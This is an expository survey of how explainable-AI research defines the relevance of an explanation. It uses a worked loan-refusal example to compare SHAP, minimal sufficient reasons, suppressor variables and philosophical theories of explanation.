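# When an AI's explanation is relevant to the person who receives it: formal accounts

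## Three things "relevant" can mean in an explanation

An AI explanation is information that helps a person understand why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. Developers train most current systems on data instead of writing the rules by hand, so even they often cannot tell why a system made a particular decision. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for finding and presenting such reasons. Engineers want explanations to find faults, doctors want them to decide whether to rely on a diagnosis, and members of the public want them when a decision has gone against them. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives affected people, in certain circumstances, a right to clear and meaningful explanations.

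Every explanation has an explainer, who gives it, and an explainee, the person who receives it. Tim Miller's survey of social science findings, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes explanation as an interaction between the two. The explainer need not be the system that made the decision. In an example from *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), a coffee machine fails to fill an order because it is still cleaning itself, and a separate smart-home app later tells the customer why. In lending, the explainer may be a second program that probes the bank's model, or the clerk who signs the bank's letter.

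### A refused loan and the ways to explain it

Suppose that a bank's model takes three features into account, a feature being any property of a case that a system or a person can consider. They are the applicant's income, debt and postcode. The model approves a loan if and only if the postcode is in a low-default area (one where few borrowers fail to repay) and the applicant also has either sufficient income or low debt. In symbols:

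approve if and only if P AND (I OR D)

P stands for a postcode in a low-default area, I for sufficient income and D for low debt. A woman with sufficient income, low debt and a postcode outside a low-default area applies, and the bank refuses her. She believes only income and debt count, so the refusal makes no sense to her. No real credit model is this simple, but anyone can see exactly how this rule reaches its answer, so if people disagree about what is relevant, the cause cannot be that the model is opaque.

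A feature attribution is a common kind of explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, starts from the model's average output over all applicants. It then sets the features to this applicant's values one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order of the features. If the eight possible combinations of features are equally common, the bank's model approves three applicants in eight, so its average output is 0.375. Its output for the refused woman is 0. SHAP assigns −0.46 to her postcode and +0.04 each to her income and her debt. Before rounding, these numbers add up to −0.375, the difference between her output and the average.

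For images, a feature attribution is usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights regions of the picture. Grad-CAM, a popular method for making these maps, estimates how strongly each part of a picture counted for or against a given label. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, retell the field's stock example, an image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An accurate saliency map of that classifier would highlight the snow and not the dog. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates maps of the evidence for a label from maps of why the model chose that label over another. The two can highlight different parts of the same photograph, so even an accurate map covers only one of these.

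A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea with a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been approved with £45,000. For the woman in the example, the counterfactual is that the bank would have approved her loan if her postcode had been in a low-default area. No change to her income, her debt or both would have led to approval.

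People easily read more into these statements than they contain. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old applicant. A bank turns her down and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee that the model will accept a $14,000 balance when she is 34. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a different mistake that people make with attributions. A reader correctly sees that a feature counted against an application but wrongly concludes that a higher value of it would help.

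Researchers judge explanations mainly by their faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the system reached its output. Plausibility is the degree to which it matches what people would expect or would say themselves. Rizzo and colleagues stress that an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant because of her postcode. "We refused you because of your postcode" is faithful, but she will find it hard to believe. "Your income fell just short of our threshold" would fit everything she believes about lending, but it would be false. Plausible but false explanations can mislead experts too. Many researchers took attention weights, numbers that a neural network computes for each word of its input, as a measure of how much each word mattered to the output. Rizzo and colleagues consider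 this a plausible interpretation that later research disproved.

### Relevant to the model, to the outcome and to the explainee

When the applicant objects that her postcode is irrelevant, she might mean that the bank's model does not use it, that it is unrelated to whether people repay their loans, or that it does not answer her question. Evidence that settles one of these complaints does not settle the others.

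A feature is relevant to the model if the system's output depends on it, under a stated definition of dependence. On this reading she is wrong, since a different postcode alone would have turned the refusal into an approval. Her income is a harder case and shows why the definition must be stated. As long as her postcode stays the same, no change in income alters the result, so income looks irrelevant to this refusal. Yet the rule does use income, which determines the result for an applicant with high debt in a low-default area. SHAP assigns her income a small positive number, although no change to it would have helped her. Researchers have proposed several definitions of feature importance, and they disagree even on a rule with three inputs.

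A feature is relevant to the outcome if it is statistically or causally connected with what the system predicts, in this case default. Postcode may be statistically connected with default, but the connection need not be causal, since moving house would not make the applicant a more reliable borrower. The connection may also have disappeared. If the bank's default figures are ten years old and the neighbourhoods have changed, the model will still refuse people by postcode. An attribution cannot reveal this, because it describes the model. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes that a positive weight implies only that the feature is useful to that model. How far a model's explanation also holds for the world is an empirical matter, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that the match varies substantially across pairings of dataset and model,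 even where average performance looks strong. This is partly because several equally accurate models can represent the same task in quite different ways.

Information is relevant to the explainee if it bears on her question, her knowledge or her decision, whether or not she already thinks it matters. She thinks that income and debt matter, but her postcode decided the outcome. From a letter that covered only income and debt, she would learn that both were satisfactory and be as puzzled as before. Learning about the postcode would answer her question, correct her false belief and show her that paying off more debt before reapplying would be wasted effort. Her own opinion still matters to the explainer, because she might mistake a letter containing only the word "postcode" for a clerical error.

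Small changes to the case make the differences between the three senses clearer. Suppose she has not missed a payment in ten years. Her record probably predicts repayment, and she would raise it first in an argument with the bank, but the model has no input for it. With the outdated default figures, the postcode is relevant to the model and to her but is no longer connected with default. The bank's income threshold matters to the rule as a whole, and income is presumably related to repayment, but the exact figure is of little use to someone a pay rise wouldn't help.

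The same separation arises in American lending regulation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices that lenders send after a refusal, requires a lender that relies on a scoring system to disclose the factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of their car, helps predict creditworthiness. All three senses appear in that requirement, and the regulator gives priority to relevance to the model. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. The commentary does advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also accepts more than one method of picking out the main reasons, so which reasons the applicant receives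 can depend on the lender's choice of comparison. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

### Definitions that build in an audience

Murdoch and colleagues, in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), made relevance one of three tests of a good interpretation and left a human audience to judge it. They call knowledge relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem in some domain. This definition combines relevance to the explainee with relevance to the outcome, since the knowledge concerns relationships in the domain. It suits a scientist studying loan default better than it suits a woman who wants to know how one bank's rule affected her application.

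Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a system, given the recipient's background knowledge. An explanation that helps an engineer debug a model will therefore differ from one that justifies refusing a loan. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) advises researchers to state their intended audience and the decisions they aim to support.

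Two recent definitions formally include the audience. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation as a representation of a model made for an audience A, in a language L, for a purpose P. They call (A, L, P) the context of the explanation. A model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, uses language the audience can understand, and serves the purpose. Their test case is a regression with 10,000 features, which is a formula that adds up 10,000 weighted inputs. The sentence "all 10,000 features combine additively" is true of that model, but it gives most audiences no information about why the model makes a given prediction, so for them it probably fails as an explanation.

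Merry and colleagues also conclude that a feature attribution is not yet an explanation, because it makes no claim about the model's behaviour that anyone could check. In the loan example, "Postcode: −0.46" is evidence that might help to support a claim such as "The model refuses every applicant outside the low-default areas, whatever their income." That claim is only about the model, and Merry and colleagues say explicitly that a full and valid explanation can describe a model that is wrong about the world. Their definition therefore ensures that an explanation is relevant to the model, but leaves its relevance to the outcome as a separate question.

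In August 2026, Leue and colleagues compared four earlier definitions and merged most of their parts. In their version, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a representative R of a target group G understanding a matter X, in a context C and with a goal θ. The representative has the background knowledge and processing abilities typical of the group. They say "contributes to" because explaining usually takes several exchanges. A stricter version adds that the information must be provably correct and measurably improve understanding. This excludes the comforting falsehood about the income threshold, even if the applicant would find it plausible.

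However, an explanation designed for a typical member of a group may leave out what a particular member needs to know. If most refused applicants know that lenders look at postcodes, for example, the explanation may not mention this, even though this applicant needs to hear it. Finding out whether her false belief is typical would require a survey, since it can't be worked out from the definition.

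Neither definition settles what relevance is. Merry and colleagues leave it implicit in the condition that an explanation meet its purpose. Leue and colleagues list the information's relevance to the explanation's goal alongside its complexity and completeness, but deliberately keep their scheme too general to specify what relevance is. That is a reasonable choice for a general definition, but two explainers could both accept the definition and send the applicant different letters. "Your income was sufficient", "your debt was low" and "your postcode is outside our low-default areas" are all correct and easy to understand, and so is the complete rule. To choose among them, the explainer needs a standard for how information must bear on what the applicant asked, what she knows or what she has to decide. The explainer also can't assume that she shares that standard. Baber, McCormick and Apperly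 (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, hold that relevance varies with people's experience and goals, so they treat explanation as aligning the two parties' notions of relevance.

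## Which features the system uses, and which predict the outcome

We need to know which features the bank's model used before we can say how far it and the refused applicant disagree about what matters. Even for a rule as short as "approve if and only if P AND (I OR D)", researchers' exact definitions of "using a feature" produce different lists for this one refusal. Under one definition the applicant is wrong about both income and debt, while under another she is right about both and has only overlooked the postcode.

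### Minimal sufficient reasons

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any one feature were dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient reason. In the revised version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, they call a feature necessary if it occurs in all of them.

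For the refused woman, fixing the postcode guarantees a refusal. Fixing her income and debt does not, because the same finances in a low-default area lead to approval. Her postcode is therefore the only minimal sufficient reason, which makes it both relevant and necessary, while her income and debt are irrelevant. The bank approves another applicant who has the same finances but lives in a low-default area. That approval has two minimal sufficient reasons, postcode with income and postcode with debt. The postcode is again necessary, while income and debt are now relevant but not necessary. Because a feature can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another, no single list of relevant features is correct for the whole model.

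The definition has some independent support. One can also look for sets of feature changes that would change the output and include no unnecessary changes. Marques-Silva and Huang rely on an earlier proof that the features in these sets are the same ones the definition counts as relevant. A counterfactual explanation with no unnecessary changes will therefore never mention the refused woman's income or debt.

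The practical weakness is that exact logical explanations may be too complex for people to understand and may also require too much computation, as Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) warn in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*. A real credit model might have hundreds of inputs, and a set that guarantees refusal whatever the values of the others could include most of them. For complex models, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, check sufficiency only against a sample of cases, such as the training data. That makes the computation feasible but makes relevance depend on the sample. Suppose the bank's sample includes people in low-default areas with sufficient income or low debt, but nobody there with both. The bank has then refused everyone in the sample who shares the woman's finances, so "sufficient income and low debt" would count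 as a minimal sufficient reason for turning her down.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, measure how much each feature counts, which minimal sufficient reasons do not show. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff v(S) of a set of features S is usually the model's average output when those features are fixed at the applicant's values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this payoff from fixing that feature, taken over all orders in which the features can be fixed.

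As before, assume that all eight combinations of the bank's features are equally common, which makes the features independent. With nothing fixed, the average output is 3/8. Fixing the woman's income, her debt or both raises it to 1/2, because approval then depends only on the postcode. Any set that includes her postcode has a payoff of 0. The six orders give these changes:

| Order of fixing | Income | Debt | Postcode |
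|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | +1/8 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Income, postcode, debt | +1/8 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Debt, income, postcode | 0 | +1/8 | −1/2 |
| Debt, postcode, income | 0 | +1/8 | −1/2 |
| Postcode, income, debt | 0 | 0 | −3/8 |
| Postcode, debt, income | 0 | 0 | −3/8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1/24 | +1/24 | −11/24 |

Rounded to two decimals, the averages are the familiar SHAP scores of +0.04, +0.04 and −0.46. With m features, the general formula for feature i is

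φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Her income's Shapley value of +1/24 comes from the two orders that put income first. Someone who knew only that her income was sufficient would put her chance of approval at 1/2 instead of 3/8. This is true of the rule, but it had no bearing on her refusal. If "used" means having a non-zero Shapley value, the model used all three features and the applicant missed one of them. Under the logical definition of relevance, the model used only the postcode, so she named none of the features it used.

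### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang regard a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature as a defect, and have constructed much worse cases than the loan example. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, a small college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. Among the rest, it is 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours science student from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so it is the only relevant feature. Yet its Shapley value is 0, as Létoffé and colleagues show, while the urban household gets +1/12 and the field of study −1/2.

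Honours status gets a 0 because fixing it lowers the expected number of activities in three of the six orders and raises that number by the same total amount in the other three. Honours status alone settled the prediction, so it would be wrong to read the 0 as "made no difference".

The college example uses numbers chosen to cancel, so we also need to know how often such faults occur. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score in 99.67% of these functions, outranks a relevant feature in 61.72%, and has the largest score of all in 1.9%. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts if even one of its sixteen inputs shows the fault. Counted by input, an irrelevant feature has the largest score in 1,664 of 1,048,544 cases, or about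 one in 630. These counts don't show how often such faults occur in trained models, although *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples to models whose output changes gradually instead of in jumps.

A defender of Shapley values can accept all of this but reject the standard behind it. Létoffé and colleagues call a score "misleading" when it fails to match logical relevance, and the proofs show that Shapley values can be misleading in that sense. But Shapley values describe how the expected output changes as features become known, while minimal sufficient reasons describe what guarantees the output, so the two need not agree. The way researchers promoted the scores is partly to blame. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier assurance that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives 0, but the formula guarantees a 0 only when adding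 the feature never changes the payoff of any set. The refused woman's income had no influence on her refusal, but adding it to the empty set does change the payoff.

Other replies are more pragmatic. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an article in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on SHAP and similar methods until researchers have perfectly defined their target. Some users of SHAP point to the discoveries it has contributed to in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. SHAP may well have been useful in those studies, but that does not help a reader who sees a 0 beside "honours student" and wrongly concludes that the system did not use that feature.

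*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributes the problem to the payoff rather than to Shapley's formula. It keeps the formula but gives a set of features a payoff of 1 if the set is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. The refused woman's postcode then scores 1, and her income and debt score 0. For the approved applicant with the same finances, the postcode scores 2/3, and income and debt score 1/6 each. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and the method also works for outputs with no numerical order, such as diagnoses. However, adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so the scores are never negative and don't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. Like minimal sufficient reasons, the scores are also hard to compute and, for complex models, depend on a sample.

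*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) analyses a simpler alternative, which counts the minimal sufficient reasons that contain each feature. The approved applicant's postcode would score 2, and her income and debt would score 1 each. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) gives examples in which such counts rank features in an unsatisfactory order.

In practice, the choice of payoff can greatly change the ranking. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with a tool for the corrected scores on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that there was essentially no correlation between the two methods' scores.

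### Features that predict the outcome

Both definitions so far concern relevance to the model. The simplest exact definition of relevance to the outcome is statistical association: a feature is relevant if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) presents this as the minimum people assume when an explanation highlights a feature, though this is a belief about people rather than a finding. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) turn the definition into a criterion for feature attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if every feature to which it gives importance is associated with the target, the quantity the model predicts. They consider this property necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

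Most popular methods fail the test because of suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Let y be the outcome, n some noise independent of it, and the two features

x1 = y + n and x2 = n

Suppose x1 is a noisy measurement of y, and x2 is the noise, so that x1 = y + x2. If the noise is independent of y, x2 alone carries no information about y. But x1 − x2 equals y exactly, so the best predictor gives x2 as much weight as x1, with the opposite sign.

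Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret a reading. Suppose that healthy younger patients have a reading of 120 and healthy older patients 140, that the disease adds 20, and that the two age groups are the same size, with half of each having the disease. A reading of 140 could then come from a sick younger patient or a healthy older one. The model subtracts the normal reading for the patient's age and outputs the difference, which is 20 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. For a healthy older patient, SHAP in its common form gives blood pressure a score of 0, because the patient's reading equals the average of 140, and gives age a score of −10. The only feature with a nonzero score is therefore age, which is unrelated to the disease.

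According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to suppressors. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might reject a sound model because age received a high score, and a researcher might look for a link that does not exist. Common tests of faithfulness don't detect this problem, because they check whether removing a feature makes the predictions worse, and removing age does.

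Lenders could face the same situation. Suppose a bank buys credit scores from a bureau whose northern office rates everyone 20 points too high. A model that corrects for this has to use the postcode, even if northerners repay as often as southerners. An applicant who objected that her postcode has nothing to do with repaying a loan would be right, but the bank would still have a good reason to use it.

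Suppressors also make it less clear what "using" a feature means. Across the patients in the example, the model's output is independent of age, since half of each group gets 20 and half gets 0. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases call the notion of using a feature into question, and add that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the output. The second claim holds only if the other feature changes too, as when a patient grows older and their blood pressure rises. If a clerk changes only the age on the form, the output changes. This distinction matters for discrimination, because a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be exploiting it or may be using it to remove the effect of sex from another score.

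### Objections to the association criterion

Martin and Haufe (2026), from the same research group, object in *cc-Shapley* that features can be informative together without being informative alone. Suppose that two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to score both features zero. This is a serious fault in a criterion that its proposers call necessary, because finding such combinations is one of the main reasons for using machine learning. The same problem affects PatternLocal and similar methods, which avoid suppressors by relating each feature to the outcome separately.

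Martin and Haufe's remedy is to use causal knowledge. In their main example, a patient has breakfast before a diabetes test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, so at any given glucose level a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. Causal-context Shapley values (cc-Shapley) still measure how much one feature reveals about the outcome, but they treat the other features as set by an experimenter rather than merely observed. If the experimenter sets the glucose level, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, and the score for carbohydrates drops to zero. In the product example, the two features keep their importance. But the method requires a diagram of what causes what, which a bank or hospital will often not have.

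It is also doubtful that a good explanation must leave out suppressors. The healthy older patient, for example, should be told "Your reading is normal for your age", even though age is a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations, and they tie their criterion to particular purposes, such as checking a model against expert knowledge. Even for those purposes, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications.

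*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes conditional dependence as a rival minimum requirement, meaning that a feature matters if it adds information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Age passes this test easily. But the test fails when features duplicate each other. Suppose a nurse enters the same blood pressure reading twice and the model uses only the first entry. Neither entry adds information once the other is known, so blood pressure doesn't count as important, even though the model could not work without it.

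Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, set out five families of definitions by stating when each one would class a feature as irrelevant, and they do not treat any of them as universally correct. The patient's three features get a different pattern of verdicts from them:

| A feature is irrelevant if... | First reading | Second reading | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing it alone never changes the output | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
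| Marginal: it is independent of the disease | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Conditional: it adds no information once the other features are known | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Risk-based: the best model without it predicts equally well | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Causal: setting it would not change who has the disease | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

A doctor and an engineer could therefore examine the same model, agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether age matters.

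### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values also require this choice, because their payoff is an average and someone has to decide whom to average over. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions. Observational Shapley values average the model's output over real people who share the applicant's values for the features being considered. Interventional Shapley values fix those features and let the others vary as they do in the whole population, which breaks any correlation between the two groups of features. The two versions agree in the refused loan example only because its three features are independent.

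Suppose instead the bank also records each applicant's ethnic group, which its rule does not use. The town is so segregated that members of a minority all live outside the low-default areas and everyone else lives inside them. The refused woman belongs to the minority. Interventional Shapley values give her postcode −11/24, as before, and her ethnic group 0. Observational values give −7/32 to each, because either one reveals the other. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real health data. They trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without using their body mass index as an input. Interventional values gave the index no importance, but observational values gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

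Researchers disagree about which version is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the argument to Janzing and colleagues, who recommend interventional values for almost all uses because observational values confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer observational values for risk management because interventional values test the model on combinations of features that never occur. In the segregated town, for instance, interventional values would average over nonexistent minority applicants in low-default areas.

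Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they tested both versions on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub and, for each applicant, reset the highest-ranked features one by one to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The loan result is less impressive than it looks, because interventional values in a model of that kind are constructed to identify the features whose resetting changes the prediction most. The gene result is more informative because it compares the ranking with something outside the model, although the researchers had to simulate the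 response to know the right answer.

An explanation that is true to the data in this sense can also fail the association criterion. For the healthy older patient, observational Shapley values divide the −10 equally between blood pressure and age, so the suppressor still receives half the attribution.

For the woman in the segregated town, the better version depends on what she wants to find out. If she wants to know which entry on her form led to the refusal, the interventional 0 for ethnic group is correct. If she suspects that the bank's rule excludes people like her, the same 0 could discourage her from making a complaint she has good reason to make.

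## Relevance to what the explainee asks and already knows

A list of the features the model used is not enough for the bank to decide what to put in its letter, because that also depends on what the woman wants to find out. Several philosophers and computer scientists have therefore made the explainee's question or existing beliefs part of the definition of an explanation.

### The question and its contrast class

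The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact that someone wants explained, here that the bank refused the woman. The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic itself. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason she is asking for, such as a cause, a purpose or a justification.

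The same words can express questions with different contrast classes. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which might mean "Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat it?" or several other questions. "Because he was hungry" answers only some of them. When the woman asks "Why did you refuse me?", she probably means "rather than approve me", and her postcode is the answer. But suppose another bank has approved her, and she wants to know why this one did not. Her postcode was the same in both applications, so it cannot explain the difference. The answer is that this bank considers postcodes and the other does not.

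Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a story about a tower. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. The owner says he built the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A housekeeper later gives a different reason: he wanted the shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had once declared his love. If she is right, the shadow's length does explain the tower's height, because the question is about the owner's purpose. Similarly, someone who asks "Why does my postcode matter?" could want to know how the bank's rule works or want evidence that postcodes predict default.

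Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, bring this theory into explainable AI and set out a formal version by the philosopher Giovanni Boniolo. Let T be the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. "Because A" answers the question if

- R holds between A and the pair (T, X),
- A is valid and plausible in the context, and
- T is more valid and plausible in the context than the other members of X.

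These conditions don't limit what R can be. Suppose the bank's manager was born in May. We can define a relation that links this fact, and nothing else, to the woman's question. "Because the manager was born in May" then becomes the only answer to why the bank refused her. Salmon and Kitcher (1997) argue on these grounds in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that almost anything can explain almost anything. They say that if van Fraassen adds restrictions to prevent this, the traditional problems of explanation return. For instance, he would have to say what makes a cause relevant and a birthday irrelevant, which the appeal to context was supposed to make unnecessary.

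Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the role of context. People do not invent a relevance relation for each question. Two chemists, for example, share theories that rule out birthdays as irrelevant before either asks a question. But a bank and an applicant may share much less. If the bank can choose the relation, it can choose one under which "your application scored below our threshold" is a complete answer.

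Naik and Turán would let the user choose what form an explanation takes. A chemist might specify that an explanation of how a network classified a molecule must be a piece of the molecule's structure, and the designer would then build a program that finds such pieces. They admit that this only moves part of the problem to the user. They expect it to work in forensic, medical and scientific settings, where users already have a rough idea of what an explanation should look like. The refused woman also has an idea, but it is wrong, because she would ask for a reason that concerns her income or debt when no such reason exists.

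### Making the event less surprising

In 1988, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a definition of explanation that uses probability to restrict what counts as relevant. In his view, people ask for explanations of things that they know but did not expect, and an explanation reduces the surprise. Chajewska and Halpern (2013) describe and criticise this definition in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*.

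Measuring the surprise takes some care, because the woman already knows that the bank refused her and so gives the refusal a probability of 1. Gärdenfors therefore goes back to the beliefs she would have if she did not know about the refusal but kept as many of her other beliefs as possible. This step is called contraction. Let Pr stand for her present probabilities and Pr⁻ for her probabilities after contraction. X is an explanation of an event E that she knows about if

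1. Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E), so that learning X would have made E more likely, and
2. Pr(X) < 1, so that she does not already know X.

In Gärdenfors's example, someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend knows that he worked with asbestos for years but may not know that 70% of such workers develop the disease, so the friend needs the statistic. A doctor who knows the statistic but does not know Johansson needs to be told that he worked with asbestos, and a stranger who knows neither fact needs to be told both.

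The refused woman is in the friend's position if she knows that her neighbourhood has a high default rate. Telling her this fails condition 2. She doesn't know the bank's rule, "We refuse everyone outside the low-default areas." Suppose she had put the chance of a refusal at 1 in 20, since banks sometimes make mistakes. Learning the rule would have raised it to 1. Gärdenfors measures the power of an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.95. Chajewska and Halpern prefer the ratio, here 20, because a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 seems much more informative than a rise from 0.500001 to 0.51, although the differences are equal.

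They mainly criticize the two conditions for admitting too much. "We refused you, and a coin we tossed landed heads" is an explanation of the refusal under this definition. The woman does not know how the coin landed, so she does not know the whole statement, and the statement makes the refusal certain, which gives it the greatest possible explanatory power. The bank could also add any unrelated fact to a good explanation without making it worse by the same standard. Gärdenfors also offered a stricter definition for causal explanations, but Chajewska and Halpern show that the coin statement meets that one too.

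Another problem is that evidence can raise an event's probability without explaining the event. A symptom makes it more likely that David has a disease, but it is not why he has it. Chajewska and Halpern point out that the symptom does explain why a doctor believes he has the disease. Similarly, a high glucose reading can explain why a diagnostic system output "diabetes", because the reading was among the causes of that output, but it does not explain why the patient is diabetic. An explanation that is relevant to the model's output can therefore fail to explain the outcome itself, even when the explainee is equally surprised by both.

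### Causes among the possibilities the explainee considers

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep Gärdenfors's idea that an explanation depends on what a person knows, but they require it to cite a cause. They describe the world with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that state how some variables depend on others. A context supplies the facts that the equations leave open. For the loan, these facts are whether the postcode is in a low-default area, whether the income is sufficient and whether the debt is low. What the explainee knows is represented by K, the set of contexts she still considers possible. Let X = x stand for one or more facts. In the basic definition, where she knows the causal model, X = x explains an event φ relative to K if

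- EX1: φ happens in every context in K;
- EX2: X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true;
- EX3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies EX2; and
- EX4: X = x is false in some context in K and true in another.

Roughly, X = x is a sufficient cause of φ if, when certain other variables take suitable values, changing X would have prevented φ and X = x is enough to produce φ. EX3 excludes the coin because the rest of the statement satisfies EX2 without it. EX2 excludes symptoms and other mere evidence. For example, a falling barometer indicates that rain is more likely, but holding the needle up would not prevent the rain.

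Suppose an applicant knows the bank's rule but not how the bank recorded her details. Five contexts fit her refusal. In four of them her postcode is outside the low-default areas, and in the fifth it is inside but her income is insufficient and her debt is high. Relative to these five contexts, the refusal has two explanations, "your postcode is outside the low-default areas" and "your income is insufficient and your debt is high". If her details are the same as the refused woman's, the second explanation is false. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not require an explanation to be true, but they note that this requirement is easy to add, and a definition meant for lenders' letters would certainly need it.

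Under this definition, what a person already knows can also shorten an explanation. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) uses a revised version, in which setting X to x must produce φ in every situation the person considers possible. For someone who knows the rule but nothing about the case, this is the same guarantee that a minimal sufficient reason provides. The approved applicant's postcode and income together guarantee her approval. If she already knows that her income is high enough, the postcode alone is a sufficient explanation.

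The refused woman, however, does not know the rule. For people who are unsure how things work, Halpern and Pearl let an explanation include a general statement ψ, such as "asbestos causes lung cancer", as well as the facts X = x. They intend this to cover Mr Johansson's friend, who knows about the job and needs only the general statement. But their formal conditions still include EX4, which requires the facts to be unknown. Taken literally, EX4 excludes the friend's explanation and the woman's, since she already knows about her neighbourhood.

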